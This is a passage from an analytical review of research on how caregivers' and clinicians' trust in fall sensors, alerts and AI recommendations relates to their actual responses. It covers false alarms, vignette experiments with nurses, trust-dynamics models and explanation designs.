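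Behaviour may change more slowly because it has less room to change. A care worker who already responds to nine alerts in ten can respond to at most one more in ten, however much the sensor improves. The ratio also depends on how researchers put a rating and a response rate on a common scale, so it would be unwise to apply the exact figure to a hospital.

Trust and behaviour change together, but this does not prove that trust changes behaviour. Some of the experiments that Patton reviewed found that trust statistically accounts for part of the effect of reliability on dependence, a pattern researchers call mediation. However, the experimenters manipulated only reliability, not trust. People who notice that a system is often wrong may lower their trust rating and also decide to check more, without the first causing the second.

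*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* reports two studies that followed the same people over time as they worked with an industrial robot that signalled its next movement with eyes or arrows. Trust fell after a wrong signal and rose again as the robot resumed signalling correctly. A single trust score taken after a night of fall sensor errors could therefore be out of date within a week.

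Stable trust can also hide the risk that people will respond late when a system fails. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took repeated drives with a reliable system. Their trust rose slightly over the first few drives and then levelled off. At the end of the last drive the system failed, and 19 intervened only when they had already passed a speed limit sign and were speeding. Two hit an obstacle. The drivers had relied on the system in the narrow sense of not stepping in while it seemed to be working, and that habit does no visible harm until the system fails. A family that stops phoning because the sensor has been right for six months faces a similar risk.

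### False alarms and misses

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. The standard prediction is that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert, while misses make them less willing to assume all is well when no alert sounds. Patton's account of the research is broadly consistent with this. Operators respond more slowly, or not at all, to systems that raise many false alarms. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, operators whose automation missed many events looked at the automated task more often while no alert was sounding.

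The prediction is simpler than the arithmetic behind it. Take the fall sensor described earlier, for a person who falls on 1 day in 200, and make it worse in two different ways:

| Sensor | Share of alerts that are true | Chance of a fall on a day without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Original (90% sensitivity, 2% false-alert rate) | 18% | 1 in 1,951 |
| Twice the false-alert rate (4%) | 10% | 1 in 1,911 |
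| Half the sensitivity (45%) | 10% | 1 in 356 |

Doubling the false alerts makes each alert less likely to be true and leaves silence almost as safe as before. Halving the sensitivity makes silence more than five times as risky. It also makes each alert less likely to be true, by exactly the same amount as doubling the false alerts, because there are fewer true alerts. A caregiver who acted on these probabilities would therefore respond to extra false alarms only by complying less with alerts, and to extra misses by both complying less with alerts and relying less on silence.

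Dixon and colleagues found the reverse. False alarms weakened both kinds of behaviour, while misses appeared to weaken only reliance. People seem to generalise from false alarms to the whole system, without statistical justification, and to overlook what misses imply about the alerts that do arrive. One explanation is that false alarms are much more noticeable. A care worker discovers each false alert when she reaches the resident's door. She learns of a miss only if somebody finds the resident on the floor, and she may then blame bad luck without considering what the miss implies about the next alert.

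Some experiments have found no effect of false alarms on compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes experiments in which people watched road scenes and heard hazard warnings. In the second experiment, which included false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether they were more or less reliable. In some earlier simulator studies of collision warnings, drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while in others compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. Drivers who have a full view of the road may not need the warning, in which case its accuracy hardly matters. A relative who is at work can't look into her father's bedroom instead of relying on an alert.

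The type of error an alarm makes may affect trust and behaviour differently. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of software that recognises pills, cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses did. This makes sense for pharmacists, since a false alarm briefly interrupts them, while a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. But if false alarms weaken responses more than misses do, as Dixon and colleagues found, a hospital that picks the alert system its staff say they trust more could end up with the one they ignore more often. The question is still open, and *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines it with a decision aid for avoiding drone collisions in simulated flight.

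### A game set in a retirement village

Zukerman, Partovi and colleagues (2018), in *A Game for Eliciting Trust Between People and Devices*, introduced a web-based game in which players work in a retirement village where residents live in smart homes with monitoring systems. Players can earn extra income from administrative tasks, but these take time away from looking after the residents. In the first trial, players used two monitoring systems that differed in accuracy.

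Misses and false alerts have different consequences in the village because income conflicts with welfare. In two earlier games for studying trust, the consequences were identical, so players had no reason to treat the two errors differently. In the village, a player who answers a false alert loses time that could have earned money, while a player who keeps working during a miss leaves a resident without help. Care workers face a similar choice when an alert interrupts a medication round, so an experiment with equal consequences would leave out part of what they have to weigh.

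In the first study of *Influence of Device Performance and Agent Advice on User Trust and Behaviour*, Zukerman, Partovi and Hohwy (2023) used the game to examine how trust and behaviour varied across monitoring systems that differed in accuracy and type of error. One of the main results was that players fell into types, which helped explain their trust in automation and some of their behaviour.

Differences between types of player matter when interpreting an average correlation. In a hypothetical experiment, half of the players answer every alert out of a sense of duty, whatever they think of the system. The other half answer strictly in proportion to their trust, responding to 50% of alerts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If trust is distributed alike in both groups, the correlation between trust and response across all players is only about 0.35, even though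 trust perfectly predicts the second group's responses. The low average correlation that Patton found could likewise conceal some people whose responses depend heavily on trust.

Researchers can't use a trust questionnaire to tell which caregivers belong to which group, though this would be useful to know. Two players with a trust score of 6 may both answer every alert this week, but after a month of false alerts, only one may still be answering. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the alerts' accuracy and see whose responses change, which the game allows.

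In the second study, the researchers examined how recommendations from an advisor agent affected players' behaviour. An advisor makes trust harder to measure because its recommendation may lead a player to visit a resident despite doubting the monitoring system, or to stay away despite trusting the system. To explain either choice, researchers would need to ask about trust in the system and in the advisor separately. The same would apply to a nurse who gets both an alert and a telephone call from a colleague who has reviewed it.

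### Army aviators and offers of help

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measured trust in automation among 17 US Army aviators before and after they used it. The aviators had an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. Automation was available for every task, and it was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two.

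Ranes and colleagues called it delegation when the aviators switched the automation on unprompted, and compliance when they switched it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance dropped below a threshold. Reliance, in the researchers' broader use of the word, was the share of time that the automation was on. Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they completed the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale.

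Aviators with a more trusting disposition gave the system higher trust scores, but neither questionnaire significantly predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The automation's accuracy also made no significant difference to its use. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both 70% and 90% accuracy good enough.

The task mattered far more. Out of 68 trials, aviators switched on the automation for resource management in 59, target tracking in 51, communications in 25, and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, rating it 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Spending 10 percentage points more time with the automation on was associated with about one extra point on the task score.

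Ranes and colleagues conclude that trust questionnaires alone cannot predict how aviators use automation. Their result is consistent with that conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because they tested only 17 people. In a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 would require almost 350 people. Having four trials per person helps measure changes within an aviator, but it doesn't make up for the small number of aviators. The study is therefore evidence against a strong link between trust and behaviour, but it provides very little evidence about a weak one. The effects of task and workload are more convincing because they were large enough to detect even in this sample.

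The workload result may not carry over to caregivers. Accepting the prompt in the simulator meant less work for a busy aviator, but responding to a deterioration alert means more work for a busy nurse, who has to leave what she is doing and examine a patient. High workload could therefore make her less likely to comply, even if she trusts the alert as much as an aviator trusts the automation.

### Do the results apply to caregivers?

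Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, and students and pilots in simulators are far less vulnerable than caregivers. A student who ignores an alarm in an experiment loses some points, but a mother who ignores one may lose her child, and a nurse may lose a patient and her licence. If little is at stake, a trust rating may measure little more than the participant's estimate of the alarm's accuracy. Trust could then affect responses more in real care than in the laboratory, or less, because people with so much to lose might respond to every alert whether or not they trust it.

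Professional training could also weaken the link between trust and response. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners and novices searched baggage images with an automated aid. The screeners complied with the aid more than the novices did, by 1.6 standard deviations, and relied on it more, by 1.3, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Trust was correlated with compliance only among the novices, and it was not correlated with reliance in either group. If nurses resemble the screeners, experiments on students would overstate how well trust predicts nurses' responses to alerts.

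But that comparison involved only 12 screeners and 15 novices. The researchers' analysis of compliance and reliance left out three other screeners, who had chosen to work without the aid throughout. These three may well have trusted the aid least, and leaving them out would make any correlation harder to find. The screeners' higher compliance is better established than the absence of a correlation within their group.

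The aviators also spent only about 20 minutes with the automation, whereas a care worker may use the same sensor for years. She has time to learn which alerts are usually true, and her trust may come to vary from alert to alert. A single rating at the end of an experiment can't capture this, so some studies of clinicians ask for a rating after each case. Events are also much rarer in care than in most experiments. A participant may see the automation miss several events in an hour, while the daughter of someone who falls twice a year might not see a missed fall for years.

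Of the laboratory findings, the effect of false alarms has the best support from real care. Several of the ward studies in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* linked frequent, low-specificity alerts to staff being less responsive, and others linked noisy data and false alarms to poorer clinical decisions. The AI Incident Database reports that staff developed alert fatigue from false alerts during a trial of AI monitoring in South Australian aged care, and that at least one resident's fall went unanswered. The staff may have stopped trusting the system or been too busy to respond, and fewer false alerts would help with both problems.

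## What nurses say about AI advice and what they do with it

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 vignettes (short descriptions of fictional patients), each with an AI system's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

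The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and, on the same screen, rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Their trust score was the average of the three ratings. They then learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They gained 10 points if they had accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice, and lost 10 points otherwise.

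| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Wrong advice | 374 | 374 | 748 |
| Total | 942 | 486 | 1,428 |

The clinicians made 942 of 1,428 decisions correctly (66%). Rejecting every recommendation would have been right 52% of the time, so their judgement helped, but not by much. On average they were too lenient: they also happened to accept 942 recommendations (66%), although only 48% of all recommendations were right. Their rejections were correct 77% of the time, but their acceptances only 60%.

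### Why clinicians accepted wrong advice

Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians' trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice, after adjusting for perceived difficulty, experience and other factors. The clinicians still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The researchers conclude that people who trust wrong advice less will not necessarily reject it.

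One reason is that they still trusted wrong advice moderately, though less than right advice. According to the study's statistical model, a typical nurse with up to ten years' experience would rate her trust on an easy vignette at about 4.8 for right advice and about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for wrong advice. If she accepted all advice she trusted at least moderately, she would accept a lot of wrong advice while acting consistently with her own ratings. The ratings for right and wrong advice also overlapped heavily. The gap of 0.77 points is only 0.42 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow bell curves, a random piece of right advice would be rated higher than a random piece of wrong advice only about 62% of the time.

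The clinicians seem to have distinguished right from wrong advice better in their decisions than in their trust scores. Suppose clinicians accept advice if it seems convincing enough, and how convincing it seems follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong advice. They accepted 84% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, which would put the averages of the two curves about 0.98 standard deviations apart, more than twice the gap in trust. The comparison is rough, because the researchers adjusted the trust gap for other factors but not the acceptance rates. The question about transparency may have narrowed the trust gap, since a recommendation can be clear and still wrong.

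The clinicians' main difficulty was telling good advice from bad. On the same assumptions, stricter clinicians would have rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and even the best threshold for accepting advice would have raised the share of right decisions only from 66% to about 69%.

Group averages can't show whether individual clinicians distrusted a recommendation and accepted it anyway, and Choudhury and colleagues did not directly test how each trust score related to the decision on the same screen. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because the trust score includes the stated likelihood of acting on the advice, which the developers of the validated trust scales mostly kept separate from trust. Clinicians also decided before answering the trust questions, so some may have chosen ratings that fitted their decision.

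The task was also outside most participants' usual work. Nurses assess and monitor patients and call for help, but they don't ordinarily make every primary-care diagnosis or prescribe treatment independently. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was 0.70 points wider among clinicians with more than ten years' experience than among the others, and it was also wider among the more self-confident. With 68 people, these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the argument in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* that people with less training, confidence and experience are more likely to accept false advice.

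Wrong AI advice can also mislead nurses on tasks closer to their daily work. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether wounds showed maceration (skin damage from prolonged moisture). According to Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a right decision by about ten, and wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy.

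Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment even closer to alerts. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance and misleading ones worsened it, according to TDAI, the university's data analytics institute.

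Tajima's own study simulates nurses' errors. Its basic version calculates the error rate by multiplying the share of advice that people follow by the share that is wrong. For the vignette experiment, that would be 66% times 52%, or about 35%. The clinicians actually followed wrong advice in only 26% of all their decisions. The formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, whereas the clinicians accepted right advice more readily. It also leaves out the 8% of decisions in which they rejected right advice, although a second version of the model includes errors that people make when they override the AI.

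Tajima estimates that an AI system would have to be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% among novices doing complex tasks. The data on how accuracy affects reliance came from lay people predicting the outcomes of speed dates, so the figure is not specific to nursing.

### How trust changed from one vignette to the next

Across all the clinicians, trust fell by 0.027 points per vignette, or about half a point from the first to the last. The researchers had randomly assigned each clinician to one of two series of vignettes. Trust fell by 0.056 points per vignette in series A, more than a point overall, but hardly changed in series B.

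The two series used different vignettes and, after the eighth vignette, a different order of right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians also had 45 seconds for each vignette in series B and no fixed limit in series A. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results, but the AI system's accuracy can't explain them, because it was the same in both series. The decline in series A is therefore weak evidence that trust generally declines with use.

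Trust fell most sharply before the feedback had revealed any errors. In both series, the first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong. In series A, the average trust score rose from 5.04 on the first vignette to 5.38 on the fourth, then dropped to 3.56 on the fifth. In series B, the average on the fifth vignette was 3.54. The clinicians gave these ratings before they learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong, so they must have been reacting to the vignette or the recommendation. Only 28 of the 68 clinicians accepted the fifth recommendation.

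A trust score in this experiment is therefore partly a judgement of one recommendation and partly an attitude to the system. Clinicians could compare each diagnosis with the symptoms on the screen. A care worker who gets a fall alert from another room can't check it until she gets there, so her trust has to depend more on the sensor's past performance.

When clinicians rated their trust in one recommendation a point higher, they rated their trust in the next 0.27 points higher on average. They may have carried an impression of the system forward, or they may have had habits in how they used the scale. The analysis didn't include whether the previous recommendation had been right, so it can't show how much an error reduces later trust.

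Clinicians' attitudes before the experiment also mattered. Those who were one point keener to use AI in their work, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave trust scores 0.39 points higher. Their general trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this keenness. General trust may still matter, because the two attitudes probably overlap, but the result gives hospitals little reason to expect a general trust score to predict how staff judge a particular recommendation.

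*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed after each piece of right or wrong advice. In each of 40 trials, 75 people chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after right advice.

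Trust dropped by 5.0 points when people gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice, but by only 3.7 when they kept their correct answer. Nurses might similarly lose less trust over a bad recommendation that they catch in time. But an error that someone catches is as much evidence about the system's accuracy as one that harms a patient, so experienced staff who catch most errors could trust the system too much.

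### A simple model of changing trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of how trust changes with experience. It treats trust as the mean of a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution for a quantity between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which act as running totals of good and bad experience:

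trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If the amount for failures is larger, failures count for more. Take a nurse who starts with α = 3 and β = 2, and suppose that a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2. If the system gives four right recommendations and then two wrong ones, as at the start of both vignette series, her trust changes as follows:

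| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| After four successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| After the first failure | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| After the second failure | 7 | 6 | 0.54 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of nurses. They show how slowly trust can recover, since the system would now need 14 successes in a row to bring her trust back to 0.78.

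Failures can affect trust more than successes even if people give both the same weight. Someone who expects an aid to be right 71% of the time is more surprised when it is wrong than when it is right. Under the model, with equal weights, a failure would lower that person's trust about 2.4 times as much as a success would raise it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, average trust at the end was about 71 out of 100, and failures moved trust about 2.7 times as much as successes. Most of the asymmetry could therefore come from averaging rather than from a special sensitivity to errors.

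Better evidence that failures carry extra weight comes from where trust settles in the long run. If the system is right in a share r of cases, and w_s and w_f are the amounts that a success and a failure add, trust in the model approaches

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights, this is r, so trust would match the system's accuracy. If failures count double, trust settles at 0.54 for a system that is 70% accurate, 0.67 for one that is 80% accurate and 0.82 for one that is 90% accurate. Yang and colleagues tested aids with these three levels of accuracy, and average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 out of 100. The figures are close, but they are comparable only if a trust rating of 57 means the same as a probability of 0.57 and if trust had settled after 40 trials. Guo and Yang estimated the weights directly from another experiment, in which 39 people worked with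 simulated drones, and found that failures weighed more than successes for most participants.

If 18% of a fall sensor's alerts are true, a caregiver who counts failures double would end up with a trust of about 0.10. She would undertrust the sensor even after years of using it, because more experience doesn't correct how she weights failures.

The model also implies that trust becomes harder to change with experience. A nurse with α = 70 and β = 20 has the same trust (0.78) as the nurse in the example after four successes, but ten times as much experience. One failure would lower her trust to 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the other nurse. This stability is useful if the system stays the same, but if a software update made the system much worse, she would take a long time to notice.

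In the drone experiment, the model's predictions were typically about 7 points off on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 points for two earlier models. The model used each person's first ten trust ratings and then one rating in every ten. It worked less well for some participants whose trust swung up and down, whom Guo and Yang called oscillators. They called another group disbelievers because their trust stayed low.

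The model would need changes to describe caregivers well. It assumes that people learn at once whether the system was right, but a nurse may never find out whether a sepsis alert was justified. A care worker may also lose faith in a sensor after hearing about a colleague's wasted trips. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to teams in which people update their trust when they learn how much a teammate trusts a robot.

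Clinicians' trust ratings in the vignette experiment only partly matched the model. Trust rose over the first four correct recommendations, as the model predicts. But the model doesn't include the content of a recommendation, so it would predict the highest trust yet on the fifth vignette, where trust fell sharply. It also counts successes and failures regardless of order, so it can't explain why trust fell in series A but not in series B.

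### From advice to alerts

Accepting wrong advice in the vignettes meant adopting a wrong diagnosis or treatment, whereas a care worker who responds to a false fall alert only looks into a room. Checking is often the right decision even when the alert is probably false. Accepting half of the wrong diagnoses therefore shows poor judgement, but responding to half of the false alerts could mean that nurses respond too rarely.

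The experiment's scoring treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so it made sense to accept advice that was more likely right than wrong. For most alerts, one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The system also gave advice on every patient, so the experiment couldn't test whether nurses stop checking for themselves when an alert system gives no alert.

In series B, the page moved on after 45 seconds, and 50 decisions went unrecorded. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections. Excluding them raises the overall share of correct decisions from 66% to 67%, but lowers the share of correct advice that clinicians in series B rejected from 18% to 11%. The researchers had trust ratings for all 50 recommendations, which could have helped show whether the clinicians were leaning towards acceptance.

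Another weakness is that the researchers did not randomise which recommendations were wrong or where they appeared, so part of the 0.77-point trust gap could come from the particular vignettes or their positions. GPT-4 drafted the vignettes using a 2010 medical textbook as a reference, and only one outside physician reviewed them. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently verified that they were nurses or physicians.

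Other studies have also found that clinicians sometimes accept incorrect recommendations. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 10 of the 57 studies that measured trust described over-reliance or related biases. The 50% figure is specific to this experiment's vignettes, however, and would probably change if the wrong advice were easier or harder to spot.

### Romanian nurses and the intention to override

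*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025 about alerts they might reject. The hospital was gradually introducing AI tools into its electronic records, including colour-coded deterioration scores that prompted nurses to escalate care. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools.

The survey measured override intention with eight scenarios, in which nurses reported how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk and the nurse dismisses the alert. Dismissing it may be right if the patient really is stable, so a high score on this scale could reflect good judgement as easily as unwarranted distrust. In the vignette experiment, by contrast, rejections could be classed as correct or incorrect, and 77% were correct.

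The average score was 14.3 on a scale from 8 to 40, or about 1.8 out of 5 per scenario, so most nurses said they were unlikely to override the AI. The researchers also measured alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and psychological safety. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it. Psychological safety is the belief that team members can raise concerns and admit mistakes without suffering for it.

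Alert fatigue had the strongest association with override intention. After adjustment for the other factors, nurses who scored 5 points higher on the fatigue scale, which runs from 12 to 60, scored 1.6 points higher on override intention. Part of this link may come from overlap between the two sets of questions, since one fatigue item, "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them", is similar to the questions about overriding. The strength of the link is also uncertain, because the published correlation is 0.38 but the average scores of nurses with low, medium and high fatigue imply a correlation of about 0.5.

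Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and override intention. This indirect association was 0.14 among nurses who reported low psychological safety and 0.04 among those who reported high psychological safety. Nurses with more psychological safety were also less inclined to override alerts overall. Nurses who can openly question an alert that conflicts with their judgement may have less reason to dismiss it quietly.

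That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because the nurses answered everything in one sitting. Frequent disagreement with alerts could itself cause fatigue and distress, or a badly run ward could cause all of these problems. The authors conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. The survey doesn't support that comparison because it didn't measure the tools' accuracy or how many alerts each nurse received.

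The researchers describe 64 nurses (27%) as over-trusting, 98 (41%) as having balanced trust and 77 (32%) as resistant to AI. These labels need careful interpretation because the analysis formed the groups using only the six measures of workload and wellbeing listed above, not trust or override intention. The researchers chose the labels afterwards, when they compared the groups' scores on the trust and override intention scales.

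Nurses in the "over-trusting" group therefore reported relatively little fatigue, distress and other strain, and a low intention to override alerts. The survey contains no evidence that they followed alerts they should have questioned. The label also conflicts with the survey's own five-item scale for balanced trust, on which the "over-trusting" group scored higher than the "balanced" group. The vignette experiment provides much more direct evidence of overtrust, because clinicians accepted 374 recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

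The researchers also did not observe any overrides, because the hospital could not link the survey to records of alerts and responses. Such records exist elsewhere, such as those for sepsis alerts from a system called TREWS at five hospitals. Until someone combines such records with a survey like this one, it is unclear whether the most fatigued nurses override more alerts or only say they would.

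### Less trust for sicker patients

The acute-care clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* trusted AI less for critically ill patients than for stable ones. Their trust was just as low for emergency patients whose condition was still unclear. Strong distrust was rare but rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. Only 12 of the 57 respondents were nurses, and 35 had never used AI in clinical practice, so many were imagining how much they would trust it.

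Clinicians in the vignette experiment similarly gave trust scores 0.47 points lower when they found a vignette harder. Their scores also distinguished right from wrong advice less well on these vignettes, by 0.33 points, although this result comes from the same exploratory analysis as the findings on experience.

Clinicians who trust AI less for sicker patients might still respond to as many alerts about them, because a missed emergency would do these patients more harm. In an interview that accompanied the survey, one nurse said they trusted AI only "50%" and went through the reasoning independently anyway. A nurse who works this way would examine the patient after an alert but might well reject the treatment the system recommended.

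The researchers also showed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid. Ten preferred a version that let them accept or reject the change over one that had already changed the order and left them to cancel it. The researchers caution that this preference may not lead to the best results, because earlier research suggests clinicians comply less with optional alerts than with more intrusive ones.

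## Explanations, confidence figures and warnings meant to calibrate trust

The clinicians in the vignette experiment accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, although they trusted these slightly less than the right ones. Designers have tried several ways to help people tell the two apart, and each can fail at a different step. They can give reasons for an output, show a probability, state the system's known limits, report its past accuracy, or make users record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

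### How the five designs should work

Giving reasons for an alert should let caregivers check what it is based on. TREWS, for example, shows clinicians the context of its sepsis alerts. But a reason can improve calibration only if it appears more often in true alerts than in false ones, or less often. In the earlier fall-sensor example, there are 4.5 true alerts for every 19.9 false ones, so 18% are true. Suppose a message mentions a thud followed by five minutes without movement, and this pattern is ten times as common in true alerts as in false ones. The odds become 45 to 19.9, and the chance of a fall rises to 69%. If the message mentions only a "sudden change of posture", which triggers every alert, the chance is still 18%, so the design fails if that message makes the alert more convincing.

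A probability should save caregivers from having to estimate the chance that an alert is true. For this to work, the figure has to match reality, so that about 70% of the alerts marked 70% are true. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity alerts, also calls this property calibration. A figure that is correct in the laboratory can be wrong at home, where falls are rarer. If half of the laboratory recordings are falls, 98% of the same sensor's alerts are true, and a display showing "98%" is correct. In the home of someone who falls on 1 day in 200, the correct figure is 18%. Even that figure could mislead a care worker into not going, although the harm of a missed fall makes it right to go.

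Warnings about a system's limits should make people sceptical where the system is weak. "This camera often misses falls behind the sofa" is useful to a daughter who knows her father sits there. "The system can make mistakes" applies equally to every alert, so it may lower her trust in all of them without helping her tell which are false. A warning also fails when people can't recognise that it applies to the case in front of them.

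Feedback on past accuracy should correct false impressions, such as those of a nurse who remembers failures better than successes. It can't do this if nobody finds out which alerts were true, or if there are too few alerts to judge. People may also give more weight to what they have seen for themselves. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they were told about. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* likewise described trust as developing through experience with a system.

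Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer should keep that answer from becoming their starting point. Ventura and colleagues also cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance, even when explanations are available. But it only works when users have information on which to base a judgment. A ward nurse can record how worried she is about a patient before she opens the risk score, whereas a daughter at work relies on the sensor to tell her whether her father has fallen.

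### A sepsis treatment aid and 24 clinicians

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of explanations with a working medical model in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They studied 24 intensive-care clinicians using an aid based on the AI Clinician, a model published in 2018. The model assigned each sepsis patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements. From 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), it then chose the one with the best estimated survival.

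The aid recommended treatments rather than raising alerts. Nobody could establish whether its recommendations were right, because the records don't show how the same patient would have done on another treatment. The study could measure whether clinicians accepted the advice, but not whether their trust was calibrated.

Each clinician made decisions about four patients from real hospital records while thinking aloud. The order of the patients was random, but the displays always came in the same order:

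1. No AI recommendation.
2. A recommendation in text.
3. The text plus a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the model's view of the patient.
4. The text plus a chart ranking five possible treatments and showing how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients.

Compared with text alone, the chart of measurements raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and their ratings of how much the AI added to their confidence by 1.08 points. Some of this increase may be due to practice, because everyone saw the text-only version first. Clinicians also rated cases as 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than with no AI, perhaps because they had more to consider.

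Their decisions changed much less. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with every version of the recommendation, and 33% of the time when they could not see it. With 24 decisions per display, the gap amounts to two decisions. The sample was so small that an explanation could have raised or lowered agreement by 25 percentage points without the study reliably detecting it. Agreement was also an imperfect sign of influence, because in two of the four cases the AI recommended what most senior physicians chose without seeing its recommendation.

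The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud revealed differences that the agreement rate had hidden:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without them |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted, adjusted or postponed parts of them in half of their decisions |
| Consider | 3 | Followed them in 3 of 9 decisions and otherwise decided alone |
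| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One of the negotiators agreed with a recommendation to give a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A log that recorded only acceptance and override would probably count this as an override, although the advice had shaped the plan. Negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for the others. Some clinicians who ignored the AI still became less sure of their own decisions when its advice differed. The patterns did not appear to depend on seniority, and both clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were senior physicians.

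A more basic weakness of the chart of measurements was that it showed why the model had placed a patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group. One clinician rejected the advice, unable to see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product, was a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors. The recommended doses also put clinicians off, and one compared 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

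### What later studies found

Later studies have mostly confirmed that explanations can raise trust, but the evidence about their effect on decisions is less consistent. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* is more relevant to alerts because it used a model that predicts deterioration. It compared three kinds of explanation: the measurements that contributed most to the risk score, the changes that would have altered the score, and simple rules. All three increased clinicians' trust in the model and their understanding of it.

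Reviews report more mixed results. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations could raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Clear and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise it, while confusing ones could reduce it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and did not change significantly in four.

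Clinicians sometimes rely on AI advice even when they say they are sceptical of it, according to research by Gaube and colleagues cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep scoring. The paper also cites a later experiment by Gaube's group in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts gained no significant benefit.

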